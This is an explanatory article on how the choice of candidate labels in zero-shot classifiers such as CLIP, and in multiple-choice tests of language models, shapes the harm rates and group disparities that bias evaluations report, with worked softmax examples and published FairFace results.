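# How the choice of candidate labels shapes the harms an evaluation finds

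## Background: fixed lists of labels and the harms they are used to count

Many tests of AI systems depend on a fixed list of categories. An evaluator shows the system an item, the system must assign it to one of the categories, and the evaluator counts how often it chooses one that demeans someone. For example, to test whether an image model describes people in degrading terms, an evaluator might show it a photograph of a child. The model must choose from a list of descriptions that includes "man", "woman", "animal" and "thief", but not "child". If it chooses "thief", the evaluator records a harmful error.

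That record is correct, since the model did attach the word "thief" to a picture of a child. But the list didn't include "child", the most accurate description, and nobody can tell from the record whether the model would have chosen it if it had been there. The test's result therefore depends on both the model and the list a person wrote. Each entry on that list is a *candidate label*, and the complete list is the *label set*.

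### CLIP and classifiers made of words

The example follows a test of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and ran the test once without the label "child" and once with it. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a long row of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns text into a row of the same length. Each row is called an embedding. Because the embeddings have the same length, a computer can calculate how similar any picture is to any text.

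The two encoders learn from pictures that already have text attached. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and fed them to the model in batches. A batch of four pictures and their four captions has sixteen possible pairings, four real and twelve false. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of the real pairs become more alike and those of the false pairs less alike. The actual batches held 32,768 pairs, so each had about a billion false pairings.

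This procedure does not require a list of categories. Typical image classifiers of the time learned from pictures that people had sorted into a fixed set of classes, so adding a class meant collecting and sorting more pictures. To sort holiday photographs with CLIP, a person types "beach", "mountain" and "restaurant", usually inside a short sentence such as "A photo of a beach". The text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and the program returns the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. This is *zero-shot classification*, which means sorting items into categories named in words, with no training on examples of those categories. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the embedded labels as the fixed weights of the classifier. The list is therefore part of the classifier, and changing a word in it produces a different classifier from the same model.

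Radford and colleagues saw that CLIP would let people build their own classifiers ("roll your own classifier"), and their example of a worrying use is a shop that searches pictures from its own floor for shoplifters. CLIP would return an answer even though shoplifting may not be visible in a photograph, because some label is always the most similar to the image. Radford and colleagues also note that CLIP can only pick from the concepts on the list, whereas a captioning model, which writes its own description, could produce a word that nobody had thought to supply.

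The original CLIP is more than five years old by the end of 2026, but its method is still widely used. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) calls it a standard building block for image generators, models that combine vision with language, and programs that analyse video or outline objects in pictures. These systems reuse CLIP's encoders or work from its embeddings. Most models that handle both pictures and text still rely on a vision encoder trained separately beforehand, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). CLIP-style training is a common way to produce one. This reliance may not last, since Brown and colleagues note that some recent models train the encoder from scratch together with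 the language model, and others process image patches directly without an encoder.

A chatbot with a CLIP-style encoder does not normally choose from a typed list, so the missing "child" label does not affect it in the same way. The problem returns whenever a tester gives the chatbot a list to choose from. CLIP is a good first example because its list is easy to see and edit.

### Denigration among the harms of representation

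A model that calls a child a thief does harm even though no one loses a job or a loan. The vocabulary for this kind of harm comes largely from Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who gave a lecture called "The Trouble with Bias" at a machine-learning conference in December 2017. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports that her main distinction was between allocative and representational harms. A system causes allocative harm when it gives or withholds an opportunity or a resource, for instance by turning down women who apply for mortgages. It causes representational harm when it reinforces the subordination of a group along lines of identity, whether or not anyone withholds a resource.

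Crawford divided representational harm into five types, which *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) lists as stereotyping, denigration, recognition, ex-nomination and under-representation. Recognition here means a failure to recognise, as when a camera does not detect a dark-skinned face. Ex-nomination means leaving the dominant group unnamed, as though it were the default.

Definitions of denigration differ, which affects what gets counted. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the use of "culturally or historically derogatory terms", so the harm depends on the words themselves. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) refers more broadly to offensive or disparaging outputs. The broader version fits image labels better. "Gorilla" is a correct label for a picture of a gorilla, but it became an insult when Google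 Photos applied it to Black people, because of the long history of likening Black people to apes. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to distinguish tags that are demeaning wherever they appear, such as racial epithets, from tags that are demeaning only when applied to certain pictures. A *denigration harm*, then, is harm done when a system describes people in demeaning terms, for instance as animals or criminals. Animal labels demean people by denying that they are human, while crime labels fit a pattern that *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) describes as stigmatising on the basis of "immorality, danger, or deviance".

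Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms concern the standing of whole groups and so affect every member, including people who never appear in a test photograph. A count of mislabelled pictures is at best an indirect sign of these harms. Katzman and colleagues also describe erasure, a harm that a label set can cause by omission. An image tagger that has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah will leave the menorah out of every description, however well its encoder distinguishes a menorah from a candlestick.

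### Harm rates and disparities

To turn such harms into a number, an evaluator has to draw up two lists. The label set contains everything the model may return. A shorter list, drawn from it, contains the labels that the evaluator will count as harmful. The *harm rate* is the share of items that end up under a label on the shorter list. If a group A supplies *n* photographs and *k* of them receive such a label, the harm rate for A is

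*h*(A) = *k* / *n*.

A *disparity* compares the harm rates of two groups, either as a difference, *h*(A) − *h*(B), or as a ratio, *h*(A) / *h*(B). One can change while the other stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 1,000 photographs from each group, and that 60 from group A and 20 from group B receive a harmful label. The harm rates are 6% and 2%, so the difference is four percentage points and the ratio is three. If the evaluator adds a harmless label that replaces the harmful label on half of the affected photographs in each group, the rates fall to 3% and 1%. The difference halves to two points, but the ratio is still three. If the new label instead replaces the harmful label on ten photographs from each group, the rates fall to 5% and 1%. The difference is still four points, but the ratio rises to five. A reported disparity is therefore ambiguous unless the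 evaluator says which comparison it uses. The ratio is also undefined when group B's harm rate is zero.

Harm rates and disparities are also based on different ideas of what is wrong. Katzman and colleagues call a method "incidence-based" if it checks whether tags identified in advance as problematic appear at all, on the assumption that nobody should receive them. A "distribution-based" method compares how often tags are applied to pictures of different groups. It can reveal a problem even when the tags are accurate and polite, for example if pictures of men mostly receive words for professions and pictures of women mostly receive words for appearance. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that labeled a tenth of the people in every group as thieves would show no disparity but a high harm rate.

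Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify all the problematic tags beforehand, even with extensive background knowledge. Harm rates have the same limit because they leave out any insult the evaluator did not foresee.

### The same structure in other tests

Multiple-choice tests of language models have the same parts under other names. The item is a question, the candidate labels are the lettered answers, and the evaluator decides in advance which answers show bias or danger. For example, the model might read a short story in which a wallet disappears from a room where an old man and a young man were sitting, and then be asked who took it. If the only answers are "the old man" and "the young man", the model has to accuse one of them without evidence. This is a *forced choice*, a format in which the model must pick one of the listed substantive options and cannot answer neutrally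 or abstain. A third answer such as "the story does not say" would be a *neutral option*, a listed answer that takes no side. Other neutral options are "no preference" and "don't know". The missing label "child" is a substantive description that happens to be harmless and true, so adding it would give the model a better answer but no way to decline.

An evaluator can also drop the options and let the model write what it likes. This *open-ended format* usually still relies on a list of categories, because somebody has to sort the free text before anyone can count it. The person, rule or second model that does the sorting is called the *grader*. Tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, work the same way. The grader reads a log of what the agent did and files it under, say, "completed the task honestly" or "cheated". If an agent stopped halfway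 to ask for permission, the grader has to choose one of these categories even though neither fits.

Closed survey questions, in which respondents tick one of several printed answers, are much older than any of these. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, observes that most surveys include at least one option for people whom the other answers do not fit, such as "none of the above" or "not applicable". A person can also leave the question blank or hang up, and a language model can write that it declines to answer, though the evaluator must then decide how to score the refusal. CLIP cannot decline unless the evaluator builds in a way to do so, for example by ignoring every label below some minimum score.

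### Class design

Radford and colleagues informally use the term "class design" for the evaluator's choices about how to define classes and arrange them into a taxonomy. They list it with training data and algorithmic decisions as a possible cause of social bias. Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, some of whom also wrote the CLIP paper, explain that class design matters more for a model like CLIP because any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result. The classes in older classifiers were fixed before training by people who had to find pictures for each one, whereas a developer using CLIP can type in new classes after training.

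The term was new, but both papers trace the concern behind it to earlier work, including *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of the systems that institutions use to classify diseases, nurses' work and people. The Social Science Research Council's description of the book lists the International Classification of Diseases and the race classification of apartheid South Africa among its cases, and stresses Bowker and Star's interest in how categories become invisible to those who live with them. In the passage most relevant to label sets, which Morville reproduces in notes on the book, Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They regard this as inescapable and not bad in itself, but as an ethical choice and therefore a dangerous one.

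An evaluator who leaves out "child" has probably overlooked it rather than tried to silence anyone. Most likely, the list began as a set of race and gender categories, someone added the insults under study, and nobody asked what else a photograph of a person might show. Bowker and Star's argument still applies, because a category has effects whether or not anyone thought about it.

### What the model has learned and what the list can record

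Two questions therefore lie behind every harm rate. What has the model learned? And what does the label set allow the test to record?

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) explains that if pictures of men on the internet often come with text about crime, CLIP will to some extent learn to associate men with crime. This association is in the trained encoders, so changing the candidate labels does not alter it, but evaluators cannot observe it directly. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) makes the general point that types of representational harm are theoretical constructs, which researchers can only measure through other, observable properties. For a zero-shot classifier, the observed property is usually the top-ranked label, which depends on the other candidate labels.

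At the extremes, the label list alone determines the harm rate. If no label refers to crime, the rate of crime-related harm is zero for every model, even one trained only on police photographs with abusive captions. If the only labels are "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and the model must return one, the harm rate is 100% for every model and every group, even for a model that picks labels at random. Neither rate reflects what a model has learned. Practical label sets mix harmful and harmless labels, so the result for each photograph depends on how its similarity to "thief" compares with its similarity to the other labels.

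## How similarity scores become a harm rate

CLIP makes that comparison with a few lines of arithmetic. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps for a test modelled on OpenAI's. The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, and eight labels: "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

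### From two embeddings to one label

The program first puts each label in a short sentence, then encodes every photograph and every sentence as an embedding. In the version of CLIP that Birhane and colleagues tested, an embedding is a row of 768 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. The program rescales all the arrows to length 1, so that only their direction matters. For each photograph and label, it then multiplies the two rows number by number and adds up the products. The total is the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With 597 photographs and eight labels, the result is a grid of 597 × 8 cosines.

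Next, the program multiplies each cosine by about 100 and applies *softmax*, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If *c*ⱼ is the photograph's cosine with label *j*, the share of label *j* is

*p*ⱼ = exp(100 *c*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100 *c*ₖ),

where the sum runs over every label in the label set. The cosine *c*ⱼ depends only on the photograph and on label *j*, but the share *p*ⱼ depends on all the labels, because they all appear in the sum.

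The factor of 100 comes from training, during which Radford and colleagues adjusted the factor along with the encoders. It started at about 14, and they capped it at 100 because training became unstable without a limit.

Finally, the evaluator applies the *top-1 rule*, recording only the highest-scoring label for each photograph. If that label is on the harmful list, the photograph adds one to *k* in the harm rate *k* / *n*. Softmax never changes the order of the labels, so the top label is the one with the highest cosine. The factor of 100 therefore has a large effect on the shares but none on a top-1 harm rate.

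### A worked example

Suppose a photograph of a child has a cosine similarity of 0.230 with "man" and 0.235 with "thief". The evaluator runs the test first with only those two labels, then again with "child" added.

| Candidate label | Cosine | Share with two labels | Share with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.230 | 38% | 10% |
| thief | 0.235 | 62% | 16% |
| child | 0.250 | not listed | 74% |

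The evaluator records a harm in the first run, where "thief" has the largest share, but not in the second, where "child" does. The ratio of the "thief" share to the "man" share is exp(100 × 0.005), or about 1.65, in both runs, because the two shares within each run have the same denominator, which cancels out.

The model still scores "thief" slightly above "man" when the evaluation no longer records a harm. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. A photo-sorting program that offers "child" would label this picture correctly, so the second record is the right one for that program. A program that offers only "thief" and "man" would still label the child a thief.

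The 62% in the first run is a share of a total that has to come to 100%, so it does not measure the model's confidence that the photograph shows a thief. With the factor of about 14 from the start of training, the same three cosines would give "child" 39%, "thief" 32% and "man" 29%. The order would be the same, but the result would look far less certain.

### What an added label can and cannot do

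Adding "child" or any other harmless label could not have raised the harm rate, assuming that the evaluator uses the top-1 rule and that each label's score for each photograph stays fixed when the list changes. A photograph moves to the new label if that label scores higher than its current top label, and otherwise keeps the label it has, even in a tie. No photograph can move from one old label to another, so none can move to a harmful label.

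Adding a label does not change the number of photographs, *n*, so the harm rate changes only if *k* does. Any photograph that moves goes to the new label. If that label is harmless, *k* can fall or stay the same, so the harm rate cannot rise. If it is harmful, *k* can rise or stay the same, so the harm rate cannot fall.

Removing a label has the opposite effect of adding one, so removing a harmless label can never lower the harm rate. Rewording a label amounts to removing it and adding another, so it can raise or lower the rate.

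When OpenAI added "child" to the labels in its test of face photographs, then, the overall rate of harmful labels could only fall or stay level. What remained was to measure how much it would fall, and for whom. The same reasoning applies to the results of Birhane and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's model seven offensive labels and one harmless one and found that it put nearly 87% of their portraits under an offensive label. Repeating the test on the same portraits with more harmless labels added to those eight will give the same rate or a lower one.

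A new harmless label can still increase the disparity between two groups. An earlier example showed this for the ratio of their harm rates, and it is also true of the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the harm rates are 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and that the new label replaces a tenth of the harmful results in group A and four-fifths of those in group B. The rates fall to 18% and 2%, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 16, and the ratio from 2 to 9. This could happen with "child" if most of the mislabelled people in group B were children and most of those in group A were adults. If the reverse were true, the same label would shrink the disparity or even reverse it.

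### Constant odds and Luce's choice axiom

The ratio stays at 1.65 because softmax satisfies *Luce's choice axiom*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 to describe how people choose. As stated in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), the axiom is that the probability of choosing an option from a long list equals the probability that the choice falls within a given shorter list, multiplied by the probability of choosing the option from that shorter list alone. In the worked example, "man" and "thief" together have 26% of the total when "child" is present, and "thief" has 62% when they are the only two labels. Multiplying 26% by 62% gives 16%, the share of "thief" in the three-label run.

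Equivalently, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Luce proved that, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen in every pairing, a chooser satisfies the axiom exactly when each option has a fixed strength and its probability is that strength divided by the sum of all the strengths on the list. Softmax has this form, with exp(100 *c*ⱼ) as the strength of label *j*, so CLIP's shares satisfy IIA for every photograph and every label set. Adding the label "child" is irrelevant in this sense because it does not change the odds between "thief" and "man", but it still determines whether the evaluator records a harm.

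In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire describes a case, long known to choice theorists, where the axiom gives an odd answer. A car and a bus take equally long, and each gets half of the travellers. If some buses are red and others blue, and the model treats them as separate options, the car's share falls to a third, even though the colour of a bus shouldn't affect whether people drive.

Adding a synonym for a harmful label can also raise the share that harmful labels receive. Suppose the evaluator adds "robber" to the list of "man" and "thief", and it has the same cosine as "thief". The share of "man" falls from 38% to 23%, and the combined share of the two crime labels rises from 62% to 77%. The top-1 rule is less sensitive to synonyms, because an exact duplicate can only tie with the original. But a near-synonym will score slightly higher than the original on some photographs, which gives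 the same insult another chance to rank first.

### When the model processes the whole list

CLIP encodes labels one at a time, so each label's similarity score is independent of the other labels. A multiple-choice prompt for a language model usually contains the question and all the answers, so the wording of one answer can affect how the model processes the others.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this effect with almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were mostly customer requests, such as questions to a bank, and the options were possible topics. For each text, they measured the odds of the correct option against the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. They focused on texts where both original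 options had at least 5% of the probability.

All five kinds of added option shifted the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 after accounting for random variation between identical calls. Even adding a topic from an unrelated field had an effect, though that topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 options on the list, the odds typically shifted by a factor of more than two.

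Departures from IIA can be desirable. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%. Jev mostly treated the two wordings of the wrong answer as a single option.

They also ran the test on two small open models. The first scores each option separately, as CLIP does, and its odds moved by at most about 3%. The second was a general language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options listed in its prompt, and adding a single option typically shifted its odds by a factor of two to three. The second set-up is the closest to an ordinary multiple-choice test, although a four-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how far the odds would shift in a much larger one.

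The direction of the shift is hard to predict. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open model whose last layers let the internal representations of the options influence one another. Each time the number of options doubled, the odds of the correct answer against a fixed rival rose by a factor of 1.3 to 7.9. But in Jev, long lists of off-topic options moved the odds against the correct answer. Khan and colleagues could also predict Laya's accuracy on a full list to within 4.7 percentage points from its choices between pairs of options, so the model's top answers depended on the list much less than its probabilities did. Their evidence comes from one family of models and from texts that another language model wrote and labelled.

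The most important possibility for harm rates is that adding a harmless option makes an existing harmful one more popular. The proof above rules this out for fixed scores, but Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found that an added option can make a language model choose an existing one more often. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one task, the first candidate for a nursing job has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the second has six and three. A third candidate, with two and five, has less experience than the first in both areas, but less than the second only in clinical decision-making.

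Adding a third candidate whom nobody should hire made the models choose the first candidate more often. Averaged over every order of the candidates, the effect appeared in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. It persisted when the prompt warned against it. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect* and have also found it in human recruiters. Both models are old, and the experiment did not involve harmful answers. Still, an evaluator who adds a harmless answer to a test of a language model cannot assume that the harm rate will fall or stay the same, and has to run the test again.

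### Other ways to score the same labels

The top-1 rule discards everything except the winning label. Evaluators can instead average the softmax shares, record every label above a threshold, ask a separate yes/no question about each label, or rank the photographs for a single label. These rules react differently to a change in the label set, even when all the scores are fixed:

| What the evaluator records | Effect of adding a harmless label | Effect of adding a harmful label |
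|---|---|---|
| The top label (top-1 rule) | Harm rate falls or stays the same | Harm rate rises or stays the same |
| The average total share of the harmful labels | Average falls | Average rises |
| Any harmful label whose share is above a threshold | Harm rate falls or stays the same | Harm rate can go either way |
| Any harmful label with a separate "yes" score above a threshold | None | Harm rate rises or stays the same |
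| The photographs that rank highest for one harmful label | None | None on that ranking |

An average of the shares takes near misses into account. In the worked example, it would fall from 62% to 16%, whereas the harm disappears if only top labels are counted. Birhane and colleagues report both measures for the same faces, comparing a CLIP-style model trained on 400 million image-text pairs with one of the same design trained on two billion. For portraits of Black men, the average share of "criminal" roughly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, while the proportion with "criminal" as the top label rose more than fivefold, from 14% to 77.4%.

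The choice of measure also affects the comparison between men and women. In the model trained on the smaller dataset, the average share of "criminal" was 0.22 for both Black women and Black men, so that measure showed no disparity. Under the top-1 rule, 21.2% of the women and 14% of the men were labelled criminals, a difference of seven percentage points. The database has only 197 Black participants, so a handful of portraits could account for a gap of that size. The increase to 77.4% is much too large to be explained that way.

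A threshold lets one photograph receive several labels, or none. Radford and colleagues applied thresholds to official photographs of members of the US Congress, using 300 occupations as labels. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The top-1 rule keeps only the most probable label, so it would not have shown these associations for a photograph labelled "lawmaker".

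It is harder to judge how serious they are. With 300 labels, the average share is 0.33%, so the lower threshold is only one and a half times the average, while the higher one is twelve times the average. Radford and colleagues found that the lower threshold also let in poorer-quality labels, and they name the stereotyped occupations but give no rates for them. Agarwal and colleagues, who describe the same test, add that CLIP was not designed to give several labels to one picture, but they still consider the lower-ranked labels a useful signal of bias.

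The test also used a second label set, consisting of labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. With these labels, CLIP attached words for hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. At the 0.5% threshold, the words it attached more often to men included "suit" and "tie". One likely reason is that CLIP now applied "executive" and "military person" to both men and women, whereas at 4% it had not applied them to women. Lowering the threshold can therefore remove one disparity from the results and reveal another.

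Another weakness of thresholds on shares is that adding an insulting label can lower the harm rate. In the two-label example, "thief" has 62% and passes a threshold of 50%. If the evaluator adds "robber" with the same cosine, each crime label has 38%, neither passes, and the evaluator records no harm.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) reports a related problem in three commercial decision models: Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asks which of two tennis players is older and offers ten passages as options. Two of the passages give the players' dates of birth, and both are needed to answer, but all three models gave one of them more than 90% of the probability. When Munot offered five identical copies of a correct option, the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to the copies ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending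 on the model and the dataset. A low share for "thief" is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the label as a poor fit, since another label may have taken most of the probability.

Separate yes/no scores avoid this competition. SigLIP, a later Google model with the same two-encoder design as CLIP, is trained to score each image-text pair independently. It converts each similarity score into a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for different labels do not have to add up to 1. Some text classifiers offer the same option, called multi-label mode. With such scores, a photograph can count as both "child" and "thief", so adding the label "child" no longer keeps the evaluation from recording the harm.

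Asking about each option separately can keep scores stable but reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, adding options had almost no effect on the scores. But the option with the highest "yes" score was correct less often than Jev's choice from a list, by 8.7 percentage points. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% for separate questions and 85% for the list. Munot tested whether a threshold could pick out exactly the correct options, and separate questions did worse than the list in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The best threshold for separate questions ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, so an evaluator cannot reuse one from another test. These results are for text, and the loss of accuracy may differ for images.

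Ranking reverses the procedure by comparing photographs against one fixed label. Image search works this way, including the search for shoplifters that worried Radford and colleagues. Suppose the shop from their example has the photograph of the child, with a cosine of 0.235 for "thief", and a photograph of a man with 0.228 for "thief", 0.220 for "man" and 0.210 for "child". A classifier with all three labels calls the child a child and the man a thief. A search for "thief" puts the child first, because it uses only the cosines for that label. Adding "child" to the classifier's list therefore does not protect the child from the search. An evaluator can measure a disparity by counting how many of the first 100 results come from each group, but the search returns 100 photographs even if none of them shows a thief.

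## What happens when labels are added, removed or replaced

If CLIP's scores stay fixed, adding a harmless label can only lower the harm rate or leave it unchanged. How much the rate falls, and for whom, depends on the photographs and the labels already on the list. In 2021, Radford and colleagues measured the effect of adding one such label, "child", and Agarwal and colleagues reported the same experiment later that year.

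### The test without "child"

The test used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr with roughly equal numbers from each race. Every picture comes with an age band, a race and a gender. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) explains that these are the majority judgements of three online workers who viewed each picture. The judgements record how a person appears to strangers, which may differ from how that person would describe themselves.

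The label set had 21 entries. Fourteen named a man or a woman of one of FairFace's seven race categories. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three referred to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The exact sentences OpenAI fed to the text encoder are unknown, according to *CLIP FairFace Classification*, a set of notes on repeating the experiment. The notes use simple phrases such as "a photo of a black man" instead.

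CLIP placed 4.9% of the photographs under a non-human label. It placed 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women under a crime label. About 14% of people under 20 got a non-human label and about 18% got a crime label, both higher than the rates for older people.

The result for young people led Agarwal and colleagues to add "child" to the list of labels and classify the photographs again. OpenAI's harmless labels presumably used the words "man" and "woman", so none of them would have described a four-year-old well.

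### Adding "child"

The table shows the share of each age group that received either a crime label or a non-human label.

| Age | Without "child" | With "child" | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% | −28.0 |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% | −30.7 |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% | −14.8 |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% | −1.3 |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% | −0.5 |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% | −0.3 |
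| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% | −0.5 |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% | −0.7 |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% | −1.0 |

No rate rose, because an added label can only take images away from the existing ones. Adding "child" removed about nine-tenths of the harmful labels for children under ten, but only half for teenagers, perhaps because the word suits a ten-year-old better than a nineteen-year-old. Adding "teenager", which was still not on the list, might have lowered the rate for teenagers further.

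The new label also reversed the disparity between children and adults. Adding it moved the harm rate for ages 3–9 from 16.5 points above the rate for people in their forties to 13.9 points below it. With the same model and pictures, an evaluator who ran only the test without the label would report that CLIP demeans children most, while one who ran only the test with the label would report that it demeans people in their fifties most.

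Because the scores are fixed, any photograph of an adult that lost a harmful label must have been relabelled "child". So 1.3% of the people in their twenties, and 1.0% of those over 70, went from being labelled criminals or animals to being labelled children. That is a milder mistake, but calling an old person a child can itself be demeaning. If the evaluator had counted "child" as a harmful label for adults, the harm rate for adults would not have fallen.

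The articles' figures for people over 70 look inconsistent. Both articles state in the text that about 0% of this group received crime labels, but the table gives a combined harm rate of 10.4%. Both figures can be right only if every harmful label in the group was an animal. The table is the better guide because it gives a separate figure for every age band under both label lists. For people under 20, the text and table agree well, since the 14% and 18% in the text add up to 32%, and the three youngest age bands in the table range from 29.5% to 35.0%.

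Agarwal and colleagues give results by race only for the list without "child", so the published figures can't show whether adding that label narrowed or widened the gaps between races. If most of the Black people whom CLIP labelled as animals were children, adding "child" may have removed most of that harm, but it would have removed very little if most were adults.

### Which harmful words the evaluator counts

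The results by race depend heavily on which of the seven harmful labels one looks at. The last column of the next table is the sum of the other two because the top-1 rule gives each photograph exactly one label.

| FairFace race category | Crime label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
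| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP appears to treat White people worst when only crime labels are counted, by a narrow margin over Indian people. When only non-human labels are counted, Black people fare worst, with a rate almost twice the next highest. Counting both gives Indian people the highest rate, but the top three groups are within two percentage points of one another, and a different sample of photographs could easily reorder them.

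The high crime rate for White faces does not necessarily mean that CLIP links White people with crime. CLIP was also worse at recognising White faces as White, so a crime label could more easily outscore the harmless ones. A combined rate has a different weakness because it treats all seven labels as equally bad, so calling a Black man a gorilla adds as much to the total as calling a White man a suspicious person.

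Leaving a label out of the count is also different from removing it from the list. An evaluator who leaves "gorilla" out of the count ignores the photographs that CLIP gives that label. If the evaluator removes "gorilla" from the list, CLIP gives each of those photographs its next-best label, which may be "Black man", "chimpanzee" or "criminal". Suppose OpenAI had removed all four non-human labels and kept the three crime labels. The share of Black faces given crime labels would then have been between 16.4%, if all the relabelled photographs had received harmless labels, and 30.8%, if they had all received crime labels. For White faces, the range is 24.9% to 30.4%. The ranges overlap, so this test might have found the highest share among Black people instead of White people.

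*DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of choosing training data for CLIP-style models, tested crime words and non-human words in separate lists. Its models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any subgroup but often gave crime labels. Separating the lists cannot explain why the non-human rate was so much lower than OpenAI's, because removing crime words from a list can only raise the non-human rate or leave it unchanged. The difference must have another cause, such as the wording of the labels or the models themselves. DataComp's download program blurs every face it detects in the training pictures, so its models learned about faces from different material than OpenAI's did.

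The choice of harmful words can also change which of two models looks worse. In *Size ≠ Fairness*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on public data. On the same FairFace portraits, they used crime words, animal words and two lists of character traits from research on how people judge faces. One list has six warm words, such as "friendly" and "sincere", and six cold ones, such as "threatening" and "dishonest". The other has six words for power or status, such as "wealthy" and "confident", and six for the lack of it, such as "poor" and "meek". The figures below are for the larger version of each model, with OpenCLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs.

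| Labels counted as harmful | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Three crime words | 13% | 3% |
| Six cold traits | 55% | 17% |
| Six low-power traits | 20% | 36% |

CLIP has the higher harm rate for crime words and cold traits, while OpenCLIP has the higher rate for low-power traits. Which model looks less demeaning to a buyer therefore depends on which list of labels the tester picked.

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that developers should give priority to the trait words, especially the cold ones, because they appear far more often than the crime words. CLIP gives 55% of people a cold label and 13% a crime label, but most of that difference could come from the make-up of the lists. Half of the words on the warm-and-cold list are unfavourable, and the list has no neutral word such as "person" on its own, so choosing from it at random would give 50% of people a cold label, slightly less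 than CLIP does. On the list with the crime words, three of the 21 labels refer to crime, so random choice would give 14% of people a crime label, slightly more than CLIP does. It is also doubtful whether "passive" and "criminal" belong in the same comparison of harms.

### Replacing the harmless labels

When Birhane and colleagues replaced all 14 harmless labels with "human being", OpenAI's CLIP put 86.6% of their portraits under a harmful label, most often "suspicious person". In OpenAI's own test, the overall share was about 18% to 20%, estimated from the figures by gender and by race.

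The missing labels may not explain the whole increase, because the photographs changed too. FairFace consists of pictures from Flickr, with people of all ages and all kinds of lighting. The Chicago Face Database consists of studio portraits in which everyone has a neutral expression, wears the same grey T-shirt and sits in front of a white background. CLIP may associate an unsmiling face against a plain background with police photographs, whichever labels are on the list.

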